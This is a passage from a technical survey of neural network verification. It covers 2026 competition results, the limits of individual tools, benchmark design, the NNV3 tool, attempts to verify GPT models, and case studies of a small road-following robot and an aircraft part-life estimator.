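| α,β-CROWN | 96% | 86% |
| Vibecheck | 95% | 80% |
| PyRAT | 84% | 62% |
| NeuralSAT | 83% | 57% |
| Bright | 76% | 0% |
| NNV | 69% | 18% |
| CORA | 63% | 12% |
| n2v | 57% | 22% |
| SuperSimple | 53% | 17% |
| nnenum | 50% | 3% |
| ACT | 48% | 39% |

The table leaves out SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers are not proofs, and Agate, which had a bug that invalidated its counterexamples. ACT's 39% depends mostly on one benchmark whose results are doubtful, as explained below.

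Every tool settled a smaller share of the questions about the other networks. The two groups of questions are not equally difficult, so comparing the tools is more informative than looking at the size of any one tool's drop. The share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points for α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, while most of the lower-ranked tools settled less than a quarter of the second group. A user with a sigmoid network or a Transformer has perhaps four general-purpose tools worth trying.

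Supporting many architectures also doesn't mean a tool performs well on ordinary ones. NNV's team entered it in all 24 benchmarks in the main track. It settled at least one instance in 19 and proved at least one property in 14. Bright accepts far fewer kinds of network but settled more ReLU instances than NNV. On a large image classifier with residual connections, Bright settled 140 of 200 instances, compared with 110 for PyRAT and 90 for NNV.

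As in 2022, the leading tool had few gaps. α,β-CROWN settled at least as many instances as any other tool on 22 of the 24 benchmarks. It settled one fewer than the top tool on the classifier just mentioned, and far fewer on the vision transformers.

### Results by kind of network

| Network | Parameters | Instances | Tools that settled any | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator and digit classifier, ReLU and sigmoid | under 1 million | 72 | 10 | all 72, by six tools |
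| Database and video-streaming networks, ReLU and sigmoid | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 8 | all 194, by α,β-CROWN |
| Residual networks (ResNets) for 100 categories of photograph | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 9 | 160 (80%), by α,β-CROWN |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 4 | all 18, by α,β-CROWN |
| Power-flow networks with sine and cosine | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 8 | 68 (98.6%), by α,β-CROWN |
| Road-image generators, some with transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 9 | 20, by α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck |
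| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 6 | 200 reported by ACT, then 123 by α,β-CROWN |
| YOLO object detector | – | 72 | 5 | 66, by α,β-CROWN |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 3 | 36 refuted and none proved, by α,β-CROWN |

How hard a network is to verify depends more on how much of its input can vary than on its size. VGGNet16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its instances. The road-image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the scenery.

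The first row is also easier than it looks. The network receives a 784-pixel picture of a digit and a short list of numbers describing a distortion, but the picture stays fixed and only the distortion varies. The result shows that most tools now handle a sigmoid in an otherwise ordinary network, but it is little evidence of how they handle deep sigmoid networks with hundreds of varying inputs. The organizers' overview lists no network with tanh, so the competition can't show whether support for tanh has improved since the Leiden study.

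In the power-flow networks, as in GenBaB's power-grid test, the sines and cosines come from the grid's physical limits. The part that predicts the grid's state contains only linear layers and ReLUs. Vibecheck settled 66 of the 69 instances, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40, so α,β-CROWN is no longer the only tool that handles such equations.

### Binarised networks: two pieces, but no proofs

The traffic-sign classifiers are the clearest failure, even though their activation is piecewise linear. They are binarised networks, which restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and +1 to save memory and energy. Their activation is the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones. Splitting a sign neuron at zero makes it constant on each side, which is even simpler than a split ReLU.

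Before the split, however, sign is much harder to enclose. Suppose the input lies between −r and r. Any line above the function must be at least 1 at zero, and any line below it must be at most −1 there, so the gap at zero is at least 2, however small r is. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU on the same range has a maximum gap of r/2, which shrinks as the range narrows. These networks contain many sign neurons, and each one keeps a gap of at least 2 until the verifier fixes its state.

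That probably explains much of the result, though the benchmark is small and some of its cases allow large changes to the image. It has 45 cases, with three images for each pairing of three networks with five sizes of change, up to 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one. Some of the nine remaining properties may be true, but no tool proved any of them in the roughly eight minutes allowed. Marabou, which can split sign neurons exactly, did not take part.

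A tool can often find counterexamples even when it cannot prove a property, because the search only requires running the network. It can therefore score on a benchmark without being able to prove anything about that kind of network.

### The vision transformer result

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the full score.

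That score is doubtful because the benchmark's creators had removed almost every image for which an attack could find a counterexample. They warn that this version "may not be able to reflect soundness issues in verifiers". The organizers can penalize a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, and a tool that returned "unsat" every time would have received the same score on this benchmark.

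ACT's other results make a perfect score more surprising. On the residual networks for 100 categories, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127, and the organizers penalized it for ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. These results don't show that any of the 200 answers is false. A strong attack, with 1,000 restarts for each image, had found no counterexamples to the properties, so many are probably true. But until someone checks ACT's proofs, 123 is the safer figure for what verifiers can do on these networks.

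### Networks changed to suit the tools

The benchmark's vision transformers are also atypical. α,β-CROWN's developers, who created the benchmark, used only two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation, the usual way of rescaling values in a Transformer, with batch normalisation. The networks classify about 60% of the photographs correctly.

That replacement removes a real difficulty. Layer normalisation computes

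y = (x − m(x)) / s(x),

where m(x) and s(x) are the average and spread of the values in the current input. (Practical versions also include trained constants.) When the input varies, the verifier has to bound a quotient whose numerator and denominator change together. Batch normalisation avoids this because it is linear once training is over.

Other benchmark creators have made similar changes:

- **YOLO.** The creators replaced the main body of the YOLOv2 object detector with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property is also mild: at least one of the predicted boxes must still identify the object with enough confidence.
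- **Learned indexes.** A learned index predicts where a record is stored in a database. The original design is a tree, in which the first network selects a second network to make the prediction. Verifiers don't handle this selection step well, so the creators trained one larger network to do the whole job.
- **Drone control.** One benchmark asks whether a controller keeps a drone stable. The creators replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that no trigonometric functions remain. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck then settled all 80 instances.
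- **Two-level lattice networks.** These naturally consist of parallel paths, but many tools accept only fully connected networks. Their creator stacked the paths into large layers in which most weights are zero. Some of the resulting networks have 67 million parameters for two inputs and one output.

The last change is an exact rewrite, like those DNNV makes, and its only drawback is that it uses more memory. The others produce a different network or a different model of the world. For example, a proof for the drone benchmark applies to the network that approximates the physics and doesn't cover the error in that approximation.

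The sentence classifier that accounts for nearly a third of the main track is a similar case. It receives 30 numbers derived from the output of a much larger language model, and the verifier checks only the small classifier. Whether a reworded sentence falls inside the region the verifier checked depends on the language model.

These changes make the competition results look better than a user could expect on an unmodified network. The selection of instances has the opposite effect, because for the vision transformers and the 100-category residual networks, the creators removed images that basic CROWN could easily verify. The 80% success rate on the residual networks therefore applies to the harder images.

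### Time-outs on 60,000 tasks

Verifying a whole test set gives a more realistic measure of how much computation verification takes. Ladner and colleagues report the results of one such test, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran before choosing instances for a new benchmark. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Certified" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved robustness.

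| Network | Permitted change | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 categories, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 categories, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 categories, wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| 200 categories, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| 200 categories, wide | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

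About 5% of the tasks (2,994 of 60,000) timed out, and these time-outs alone took about 35 days of computing. This is a favourable case, since Kaulen had trained the networks with a method designed to make them easier to verify.

Even five per cent can be enough to leave an engineer's question unanswered. In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher certified share, 66.0% against 60.3% for the wide network. If all the properties that timed out were true, the shares would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wide network would be ahead, so these results don't establish which network is more robust.

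Memory also limits which networks the tools can handle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that standard versions of CROWN and α-CROWN need the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread these matrices over several processors. This helps with the memory needed to compute bounds but doesn't reduce the number of cases in branch and bound.

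### NNV3: graphs, video and uncertain weights

The first version of NNV handled fully connected and convolutional networks, as well as networks that control machines. The second added recurrent networks, pixel-labelling networks and neural differential equations. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a third version, which adds graph networks, video and three-dimensional images. In the paper's comparison of 16 tools, 12 accept convolutional networks at least partly, three accept recurrent networks, and only NNV accepts three-dimensional data.

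All versions of NNV rely on star sets. A star set describes many points at once by an anchor c, some directions v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on how far a point may move in each direction:

x = c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, with Pa ≤ q.

In the toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) from the first section, with x between −1 and 1, the inputs to the two hidden neurons form a star set with anchor (0, 0), one direction (1, 2) and a coefficient a between −1 and 1. The single direction records that the second input is always twice the first, a relationship that intervals lose. At the ReLUs, the exact method splits the set at a = 0. The direction stays (1, 2) for a ≥ 0, so y = −a, and both ReLUs output zero for a ≤ 0, so y = 0. The method therefore finds the true maximum of y, 0. NNV also has faster methods that enclose the ReLUs without splitting the set.

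For video, the anchor is the original clip and each direction is one permitted change to it. For graph networks, the tool also stores which nodes are connected. Each extension needs its own rules for new layers, but most of the existing method stays the same.

The tests are small, and Tumlin and colleagues present them as demonstrations that the methods work. On a classifier of four-frame clips of digits, NNV3 proved robustness for 7 of 10 clips at changes of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, taking 35 to 38 seconds per clip on average. The results for the other three clips were unknown. The graph test checked voltage limits on a 24-node power grid, with ten instances for each of three kinds of graph network.

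NNV3 can also treat the weights as uncertain, which matters when engineers round them to save memory. The test network classifies digits and has five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. When every weight in one particular layer could change by 0.2% of the layer's range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, NNV3 proved the label safe for 69 of 100 images. One earlier method did so for 13. Each test perturbed only one layer, because uncertainty in wide layers or in several at once makes the star sets much larger. The method does not yet model the rounded arithmetic that a network with rounded weights also uses.

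NNV3 also added fairness checks. One test examined whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, could change a prediction made from census data. NNV3 proved that it could not for 89% of the people tested on a network with 24 hidden neurons, and for 87% on one with 50. When the other attributes could also vary by up to 0.1, the shares fell to 22% and 27%, and the average time on the larger network rose from under a second to 99 seconds.

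For an object detector, NNV3 gives only a statistical guarantee. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the error on 9,230 random samples, and enlarges the simpler model's output set to account for that error. This gives at least 99.9% confidence that a new input, drawn in the same way, has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set, so a rare input could still violate the property. The team tested three of the 72 properties in the 2023 competition's YOLO benchmark, and all three held with this guarantee, after about two minutes each. Tumlin and colleagues recommend the method where sound analysis is intractable. In the 2026 competition, however, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties without relying on statistics.

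NNV3 handles a broad range of networks but still has difficulty with ordinary convolutional ones. On 30 instances from an older image benchmark, it found ten counterexamples, proved no properties and reached no result on the other 20. It also cannot yet handle attention, so it cannot verify Transformers, although work on them has begun.

### GPT models

The vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million, and current language models are far larger. Several 2026 papers nevertheless try to prove properties of language models.

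NeuralSAT's developers are among those working on the problem. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen published *ZonoGPT*, which works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a way of representing sets of possible values as they pass through the network. Ladner and colleagues list the paper among NeuralSAT's publications, but it appeared two months after the competition, and none of the benchmarks they describe contains a GPT model.

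*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers individual layers of GPT-2. Researchers who study how such a model works often observe the behaviour of an attention head on one input. The paper's method tries to prove that such an observation holds for a whole neighbourhood of that input. The paper tests the method on attention in GPT-2's first two layers, with 480 questions per setting in the second (5 samples, 12 heads and 8 positions in the text), and on the second layer of a larger GPT-2 model. CROWN did better than plain intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2, so results on small Transformers may not predict results on larger ones. A proof about attention in one layer also doesn't directly establish anything about the text the model produces.

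*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a narrower approach, verifying a circuit (a simplified account of how the model performs a task) at the scale of GPT-2. It checks the circuit on a finite list of prompts, one at a time. Fixing the prompt reduces much of the computation to known numbers, which makes the circuit simple enough for exact arithmetic.

To check robustness, the method lets each entry of the last internal vector r change by up to ε. The score of a candidate word t is a weighted sum u_t · r plus a constant, so the correct word y keeps its lead over t exactly when

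lead of y over t > ε · (sum of the absolute values in u_y − u_t).

For example, if the lead is 3 and the absolute differences between the weights add up to 60, the answer cannot change for any ε below 0.05. The check is exact and needs no branch and bound, because everything after the perturbation is linear. It does not cover changes to the prompt, which pass through every attention layer before reaching that point.

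## A road-following robot that its builders could not verify

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues at Maynooth University in Ireland built a small self-driving robot and tried to prove that slight changes to its camera image would not disrupt its steering. They report in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* that none of the verifiers they tried produced a proof or a counterexample.

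### The robot and its network

The robot is a JetBot, an open-source kit car with a camera and a small Nvidia computer that runs on 5 to 10 watts. The team built a track from Lego road plates, placed the car at various points on it and took 385 pictures. They labelled each picture with the x and y coordinates of the centre of the path ahead. The network predicts these two coordinates, and the software calculates the motor settings from them. Because the network outputs quantities instead of choosing a category, it is a regression network.

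The team planned for verification from the start. They reduced the pictures from 224×224 pixels in colour to 112×112 in grayscale so that a small network would be enough.

| Layers | Size of output | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with one 3×3 filter, ReLU, max pooling | 56×56 | 10 |
| Convolution with one 3×3 filter, ReLU, max pooling | 28×28 | 10 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 256 | 200,960 |
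| Fully connected, ReLU | 128 | 32,896 |
| Fully connected, tanh | 2 | 258 |

The network has about 234,000 parameters, nearly all of them in fully connected layers. The final tanh keeps both outputs between −1 and 1.

### Robustness without a label

A regression network has no label to preserve, so its user has to decide how far each output may move. If N₁ and N₂ are the two outputs and x₀ is the original picture, the property is that whenever every pixel of x is within ε of x₀,

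|N₁(x) − N₁(x₀)| ≤ δ and |N₂(x) − N₂(x₀)| ≤ δ.

The team's conference slides give default values of ε = 48/255 and δ = 0.1 for one of their queries. This ε lets each pixel become up to 48 brightness steps lighter or darker, which is a large change compared with the 2 or 8 steps in the competition benchmark of small colour photographs. If −1 and 1 stand for opposite edges of the picture, this δ lets each coordinate move by up to 5.6 pixels.

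The team trained the network twice, once in the standard way and once with the property built into the training. Standard training minimizes a loss, here the average squared error of the predicted coordinates. The second version minimizes

loss = prediction error + λ · (penalty for breaking the property).

To calculate the penalty, the team translated the property into fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "A and B" takes the smaller value and "A or B" the larger, so the result changes gradually as the weights change, and training can improve it. For each picture, an attack adjusted the pixels within the permitted range to violate the property as much as it could. The penalty used this altered picture, while the prediction error used the original. Another procedure adjusted λ during training to balance the two terms.

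Bukhari and colleagues found that the second network satisfied the property far more often and predicted better on attacked pictures. They still needed a verifier, because surviving attacks doesn't prove that a network always satisfies the property.

### What the verifiers returned

The team first tried α,β-CROWN and found it unsuitable for regression without modification. They then tried DNNV, which translates one network and property for many verifiers. DNNV was hard to install because it required an old version of Python and outdated packages. They could install only four verifiers within it, and Marabou was among those that failed to install.

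| Verifier | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | "Unsupported computation graph detected" | 0.35 seconds |
| Reluplex | "Unsupported computation graph detected" | 0.36 seconds |
| nnenum | error, with return code 1 | 0.75 seconds |
| ERAN | unknown | 4.97 seconds |

Finally, the team used Matlab to calculate the range of positions the network might output for one picture, allowing much smaller changes to the picture than in the DNNV query. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step.

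| Change per pixel | Training | Range of x | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | standard | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 |
| 0.001 | with the property | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | either | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

At 0.01, the bounds on the position of the track's centre cover the whole picture. Even at 0.001, the range for x is 98 pixels wide, while δ = 0.1 would allow about 11.

### Why each attempt failed

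Bukhari and colleagues attribute the rejections by BaB and Reluplex to max pooling and tanh. But the convolutional first layer of the robot's network was enough to rule out Reluplex, since Shriver and colleagues note that DNNV can't run it on convolutional networks. This is an engineering limit, because a convolution is linear.

The tanh was enough to rule out BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier that Bunel and colleagues developed, because splitting never makes a tanh linear. The restriction therefore comes from the mathematics, although it didn't have to matter for this property, as shown below.

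The cause of nnenum's error is unclear. The tanh and the max pooling are the obvious possibilities, since nnenum was built for ReLU networks and DNNV converts max pooling only if the user turns on that option. The error is also a usability failure, because a return code of 1 doesn't help a user work out which of them caused it.

α,β-CROWN's difficulty with regression was probably one of usability too. Its method can bound any weighted sum of outputs, and by 2024 it had already won competitions that included the ACAS Xu property that one score is at most 1500. For the robot, let c₁ and c₂ be the outputs for the original picture. A counterexample then satisfies at least one of

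N₁ ≤ c₁ − δ, N₁ ≥ c₁ + δ, N₂ ≤ c₂ − δ, N₂ ≥ c₂ + δ,

with < and > in place of ≤ and ≥ if the limit itself is allowed. A user could put these conditions in a VNN-LIB file, or check them one at a time. But the user has to know that the tool accepts properties in this form and that its ready-made robustness check for classifiers is optional.

Under DNNV, only ERAN analyzed the network and reached a result, which was "unknown". The bounds may have been too loose over such a large range of inputs, the property may be false, or the query may have been wrong. As printed on the slides, the query converts the altered picture back from the network's normalised scale before comparing it with the stored one, but it feeds the stored picture to the network without any conversion. Whichever scale the stored picture uses, one of these steps doesn't match. The listing omits the definition of the conversion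 function, so the slides may show an abbreviated version of what the team ran.

### Loose bounds or a sensitive network

Bukhari and colleagues attribute the Matlab result to NNV and take the wide ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. However, the Matlab manual page *estimateNetworkOutputBounds* documents the function they used as part of MathWorks' own verification library, which has included it since 2022. NNV has separate commands for calculating its star sets, so the ranges probably reflect MathWorks' bound propagation method and provide little evidence about NNV.

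Wide bounds don't show that a network is sensitive, either, because they may be loose, as MathWorks warns in the manual. The team could have put a lower bound on the true range by running their training attack at a change of 0.001. If the attack moved x by only a pixel or two, most of the 98-pixel range would probably come from loose bounds.

The network trained with the property resisted attacks better than the one trained without it, but its bounds were slightly wider. This is only one picture, but it fits what α,β-CROWN's developers found in 2022 with classifiers trained only against attacks. An attack-based penalty trains the network to resist particular altered pictures, but it doesn't directly tighten a verifier's bounds.

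### Removing the final tanh

The tanh made the robot's network unsuitable for several ReLU verifiers, but the team didn't need it in order to verify this property. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values that enter the final tanh, so that N₁ = tanh z₁ and N₂ = tanh z₂. The verifier has to show for the first output that

c₁ − δ ≤ tanh z₁ ≤ c₁ + δ.

Here c₁ is a known number, which the user gets by running the network once on the original picture. Since tanh is strictly increasing, applying its inverse to all three parts preserves the inequalities:

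artanh(c₁ − δ) ≤ z₁ ≤ artanh(c₁ + δ), where artanh(v) = ½ ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)).

Suppose that c₁ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The output stays between 0.4 and 0.6 exactly when z₁ stays between 0.424 and 0.693. If c₁ is 0.95, the upper limit is 1.05, which tanh cannot reach, so we only need to check that z₁ ≥ 1.256. The same steps work for the second output.

The user can therefore delete the last operation, calculate new limits and give the verifier a network made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling. Unlike R4V's changes, this needs no retraining, and a proof about the shortened network also holds for the original. The user should round each lower limit up and each upper limit down, so that rounding can't make the condition too weak.

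Removing the tanh can also tighten the bounds. For inputs between −1 and 2, the upper line in the earlier tanh example allowed outputs up to 1.69. Applying tanh directly to the largest input, 2, gives the true maximum of 0.96.

The method works because the property compares each output with a constant. If the property limited the straight-line distance between the old and new positions, it would combine tanh z₁ and tanh z₂ in one condition, and deleting the tanh would leave a curved condition on z₁ and z₂. The method also fails for a property that compares the outputs for two varying pictures, because neither output is a known constant. It can't remove a tanh from the middle of a network either, because later layers mix its output with other values.

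The mathematics is elementary, but seeing that it applies takes several kinds of knowledge. The user has to work out that the tanh is the problem, which the error messages don't show, and notice that the property treats each output separately. They then have to edit the network, export it again, and convert the limits for every picture. Someone who thinks of the trained network as fixed and the verifier as a black box is unlikely to try this, and DNNV's automatic simplifications don't include it.

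Even then, the robot's network might have remained unverified. BaB or nnenum would still have needed DNNV to convert max pooling to ReLUs, adding about 35,000 to the original 16,000. The Matlab bounds were also nearly nine times too wide, even though they covered changes 188 times smaller than those in the DNNV query. The final tanh can't explain all of that, so much of the difficulty must come from the earlier layers or the size of ε.

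### Tools made for classifiers

Bukhari and colleagues also noticed that most of the examples that come with verification tools are for classifiers. This preference has no mathematical basis. A classifier with ten labels has to satisfy nine inequalities, one for each wrong label, while the robot's network has to satisfy four.

Classifiers are more convenient for tool developers because a program can write the whole robustness property from a picture, its label and ε. For a regression network, the user also has to choose δ, and a sensible choice depends on what the machine does with the output. For Matlab, MathWorks' *Verification of Neural Networks* similarly recommends one function for verifying a classifier's robustness and another for regression. The regression function returns only output bounds, which the user then has to compare with a limit.

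Regression can also be more demanding than classification. A classifier that gives the correct label a score of 8 and every other label a score of 2 still chooses the correct label if each score moves by 2.9. The robot's outputs were allowed to move by only 0.1.

### What newer versions have changed

Later releases have removed several of the obstacles. Since the first Matlab release of 2026, the function the team used can run α,β-CROWN on an ONNX or PyTorch file. MathWorks demonstrates it on a regression network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01. It also advises users to remove the final layer before calling the function if that layer isn't fully connected. For the robot, that would mean removing the tanh, although the user would still have to convert the limits. Another MathWorks example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for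 ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, shows how to check properties from VNN-LIB files, which can also express the robot's four conditions.

Users who work in Python can avoid editing the network by using auto_LiRPA, the library inside α,β-CROWN. It can compute bounds for any node of a computation graph, including the one just before the tanh.

The documentation can still mislead a newcomer. One MathWorks example creates settings for the tighter α-CROWN method but doesn't pass them to the function, so a user who copies the code probably gets the default method. NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* covers convolution, max pooling and tanh, all of which the robot needs. It also lists vision transformers as supported, but its detailed list of layers includes no attention layer.

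Installation remains difficult for the older tools. *Verifier Backends*, an overview by the developers of Vehicle, a language for writing properties, notes that BaB's list of required packages doesn't specify versions, so a fresh installation may pull in newer, incompatible ones. ERAN requires the commercial optimizer Gurobi. DNNV's developers offer a Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, but the image leaves out the verifiers that depend on Gurobi.

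The Maynooth case shows that people with a background in formal methods, working on a network they had kept small on purpose, could get stuck before most of the tools had analyzed anything. But it is one team's experience with one network, and it can't show how often users fail or whether the robot's property is true. The team also didn't record how many hours the work took or test simpler versions of the network.

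### A steering network designed around the verifier

A later project had more success with a similar task. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained networks to steer a simulated car from camera images on a highway and a city road. The networks used only ReLUs, and they shrank the image with convolutions that skip positions instead of pooling. The four networks they verified have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, so some are much larger than the robot's network.

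They also let far less of the input vary. For each camera position, they rendered one picture in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two:

picture(s) = clear + s · (disturbed − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

Only s varies, while in the robot's property each of 12,544 pixels could change independently. The team divided the range of s into 16 parts and used basic CROWN to bound the steering in each. More elaborate bounds took far longer to compute and hardly helped.

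The builders derived the permitted steering error from the car's motion. At 20 miles per hour, an error of 0.84 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds moves the car 0.67 metres sideways, which is the distance from its side to the edge of its lane. They compared this limit with the average error along the route, because a test based on the error on the single worst picture had rejected networks that drove well.

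| Road | Training pictures | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway | all conditions | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| City road | clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
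| City road | all conditions | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

All six highway results match the simulated drives, but the team had used those drives to choose the 1.85 seconds. The city road is a better test because the team kept the value unchanged, and four of its six results match. The verifier allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at every camera position, whereas the simulated drives used the same strength along the whole road. For the two results that don't match, the team found combinations of strengths that push the average error over the limit, so loose bounds didn't cause the mismatch.

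Ghalan and colleagues also argue that verification found failures between the conditions they had tested. On the city road, the network trained only on clear pictures had an average error of 0.69 times the limit in full fog, but 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41. Yet the car left its lane in full fog, so the intermediate strength can't have caused that failure. More likely, the car began to drift, and its camera then captured views of the road that the recorded pictures, and therefore the bounds, didn't cover.

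## An aircraft maintenance network that fits the tools

Verifiers handled a network from Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, much more easily than the Maynooth robot's network. Both networks predict a quantity instead of choosing a category. But the Collins network contains only convolutional layers, fully connected layers and ReLUs, and its robustness properties let at most 16 inputs vary.

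The network estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a window of successive sensor readings. An airline that services parts on a fixed schedule replaces some too early. With reliable estimates, it could wait until a part's condition requires work. In the benchmark description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Collins also suggests using the estimates in flight to tell pilots the condition of components. Underestimating a part's remaining life leads to unnecessary maintenance, and overestimating it could leave a worn part in service.

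Collins trained three versions on the same data. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, similar to the robot's 234,000, but take only 400 to 800 input values, compared with the robot's 12,544.

### Why a regulator would want proofs

Darren Cofer of Collins explains in a 2023 talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that some of the checks used to certify ordinary flight software reveal little about a neural network. One is structural coverage, where testers show that their tests have run every part of the code. A ReLU network does the same kind of arithmetic for every input, so a few tests can run all of its code and still miss a dangerous output.

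Another check is traceability, where engineers link each piece of code to the requirement it implements. Training sets a network's weights, and no single weight implements a requirement.

A manufacturer therefore needs other evidence that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. Cofer's terms for this evidence differ from those most verification researchers use. He uses "stability" for what they call local robustness, which is how the network responds to small changes around a known data point. His "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for, and "generalization" concerns inputs within those conditions that fall between the training examples.

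Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou to analyze a Boeing collision avoidance network, and Cofer gives an example of its unintended behaviour. As expected, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### From requirements to properties

For the bearing estimator, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turn requirements such as stability and monotonicity into formulas. If f(x) is the estimated life for a window of readings x, a simple version of the stability requirement is

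for all x and x′: if each reading in x′ is within δ of the same reading in x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t

where t is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. Both windows can vary here, so a verifier would need two copies of the network. To apply existing tools efficiently, Kirov and colleagues instead check properties around the windows in their test data. For a recorded window x₀, the estimate c = f(x₀) is a known number, so the verifier only has to check two fixed limits, c − t and c + t, as for each of the robot's outputs.

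A proof around x₀ also guarantees that the estimates for any two windows in that neighbourhood differ by at most 2t, because each estimate lies within t of c. But it doesn't cover windows far from all the recorded ones. Kirov and colleagues leave a closer study of this simplification, including calculating a limit on the error it introduces, to future work.

The competition benchmark contains three kinds of property. The sizes of the changes in the table come from the benchmark, but the hours are invented, based on a hypothetical network prediction of 100 hours for the recorded window.

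| Property | What may change | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 inputs, by 5% to 40% | the estimate stays between 90 and 110 hours |
| Monotonicity | readings shift in one direction, by 5% to 20% | if the shift indicates more wear, the estimate does not exceed 100 hours |
| If-then | readings may take any values in stated ranges | if all the readings indicate little wear, the estimate is at least 500 hours |

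Checking monotonicity around a single window does not prove that the estimate never rises as wear increases. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours for the recorded window, 80 hours when a wear reading rises by 5%, and 90 hours when it rises by 10%. The estimate never exceeds 100 hours, so the property in the table holds, even though the estimate rises by 10 hours between the 5% and 10% increases.

A monotonicity property can also hold with no margin. If the permitted shift starts from zero, the recorded window is a permitted input, and the network's estimate for it is exactly the 100-hour limit. A complete verifier can still prove such a property for a ReLU network, but it might never finish on a tanh network. The choice of ReLU can therefore matter for an ordinary requirement, although an engineer could avoid the problem by allowing a small rise, say to 101 hours.

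If-then properties resemble those of ACAS Xu and don't depend on a recorded window. An engineer who knows how the part wears can state the input ranges and expected life directly. Wider ranges cover more situations but usually make the proof harder.

Kirov and colleagues use abstract interpretation to look for proofs of their properties and simulation to look for counterexamples. Abstract interpretation encloses the network's possible outputs, as bound propagation does. They conclude from their numerical results that the combined approach can be applied to the estimator.

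### Seven tools settle every instance

In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) offer the estimator as a test problem for verifiers. They published the trained networks as ONNX files, example properties as VNN-LIB files, test data, and procedures for generating more properties.

In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 instances: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v and nnenum. Each proved 45 properties and refuted 17, within time limits that averaged just under six minutes per instance. CORA also proved 45 properties but found none of the counterexamples.

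Even nnenum settled all of these instances without a graphics processor, though it settled only half of the ReLU instances across the main track. Bright also accepts such networks, but its team did not enter it in this benchmark.

The small number of changing inputs probably explains much of the success. In the robustness properties, at most 4% of the inputs vary. If a convolutional filter reads three consecutive values from one sensor, changing one value affects only three positions in the first layer's output, and five after a second similar layer. The other neurons in these layers stay constant, so the verifier doesn't have to relax or split them. In the robot's property, every pixel could change, so almost every neuron's value could too.

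Having few changing inputs also makes counterexamples easier to find. Even SobolBox found all 17.

The estimator may still be fit for use despite the 17 refutations. A script generates the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test windows, and real sensors may never be wrong by as much as 40%. For each counterexample, an engineer would have to decide whether the network is wrong or the requirement is too strict, as happened with one of the ACAS Xu properties.

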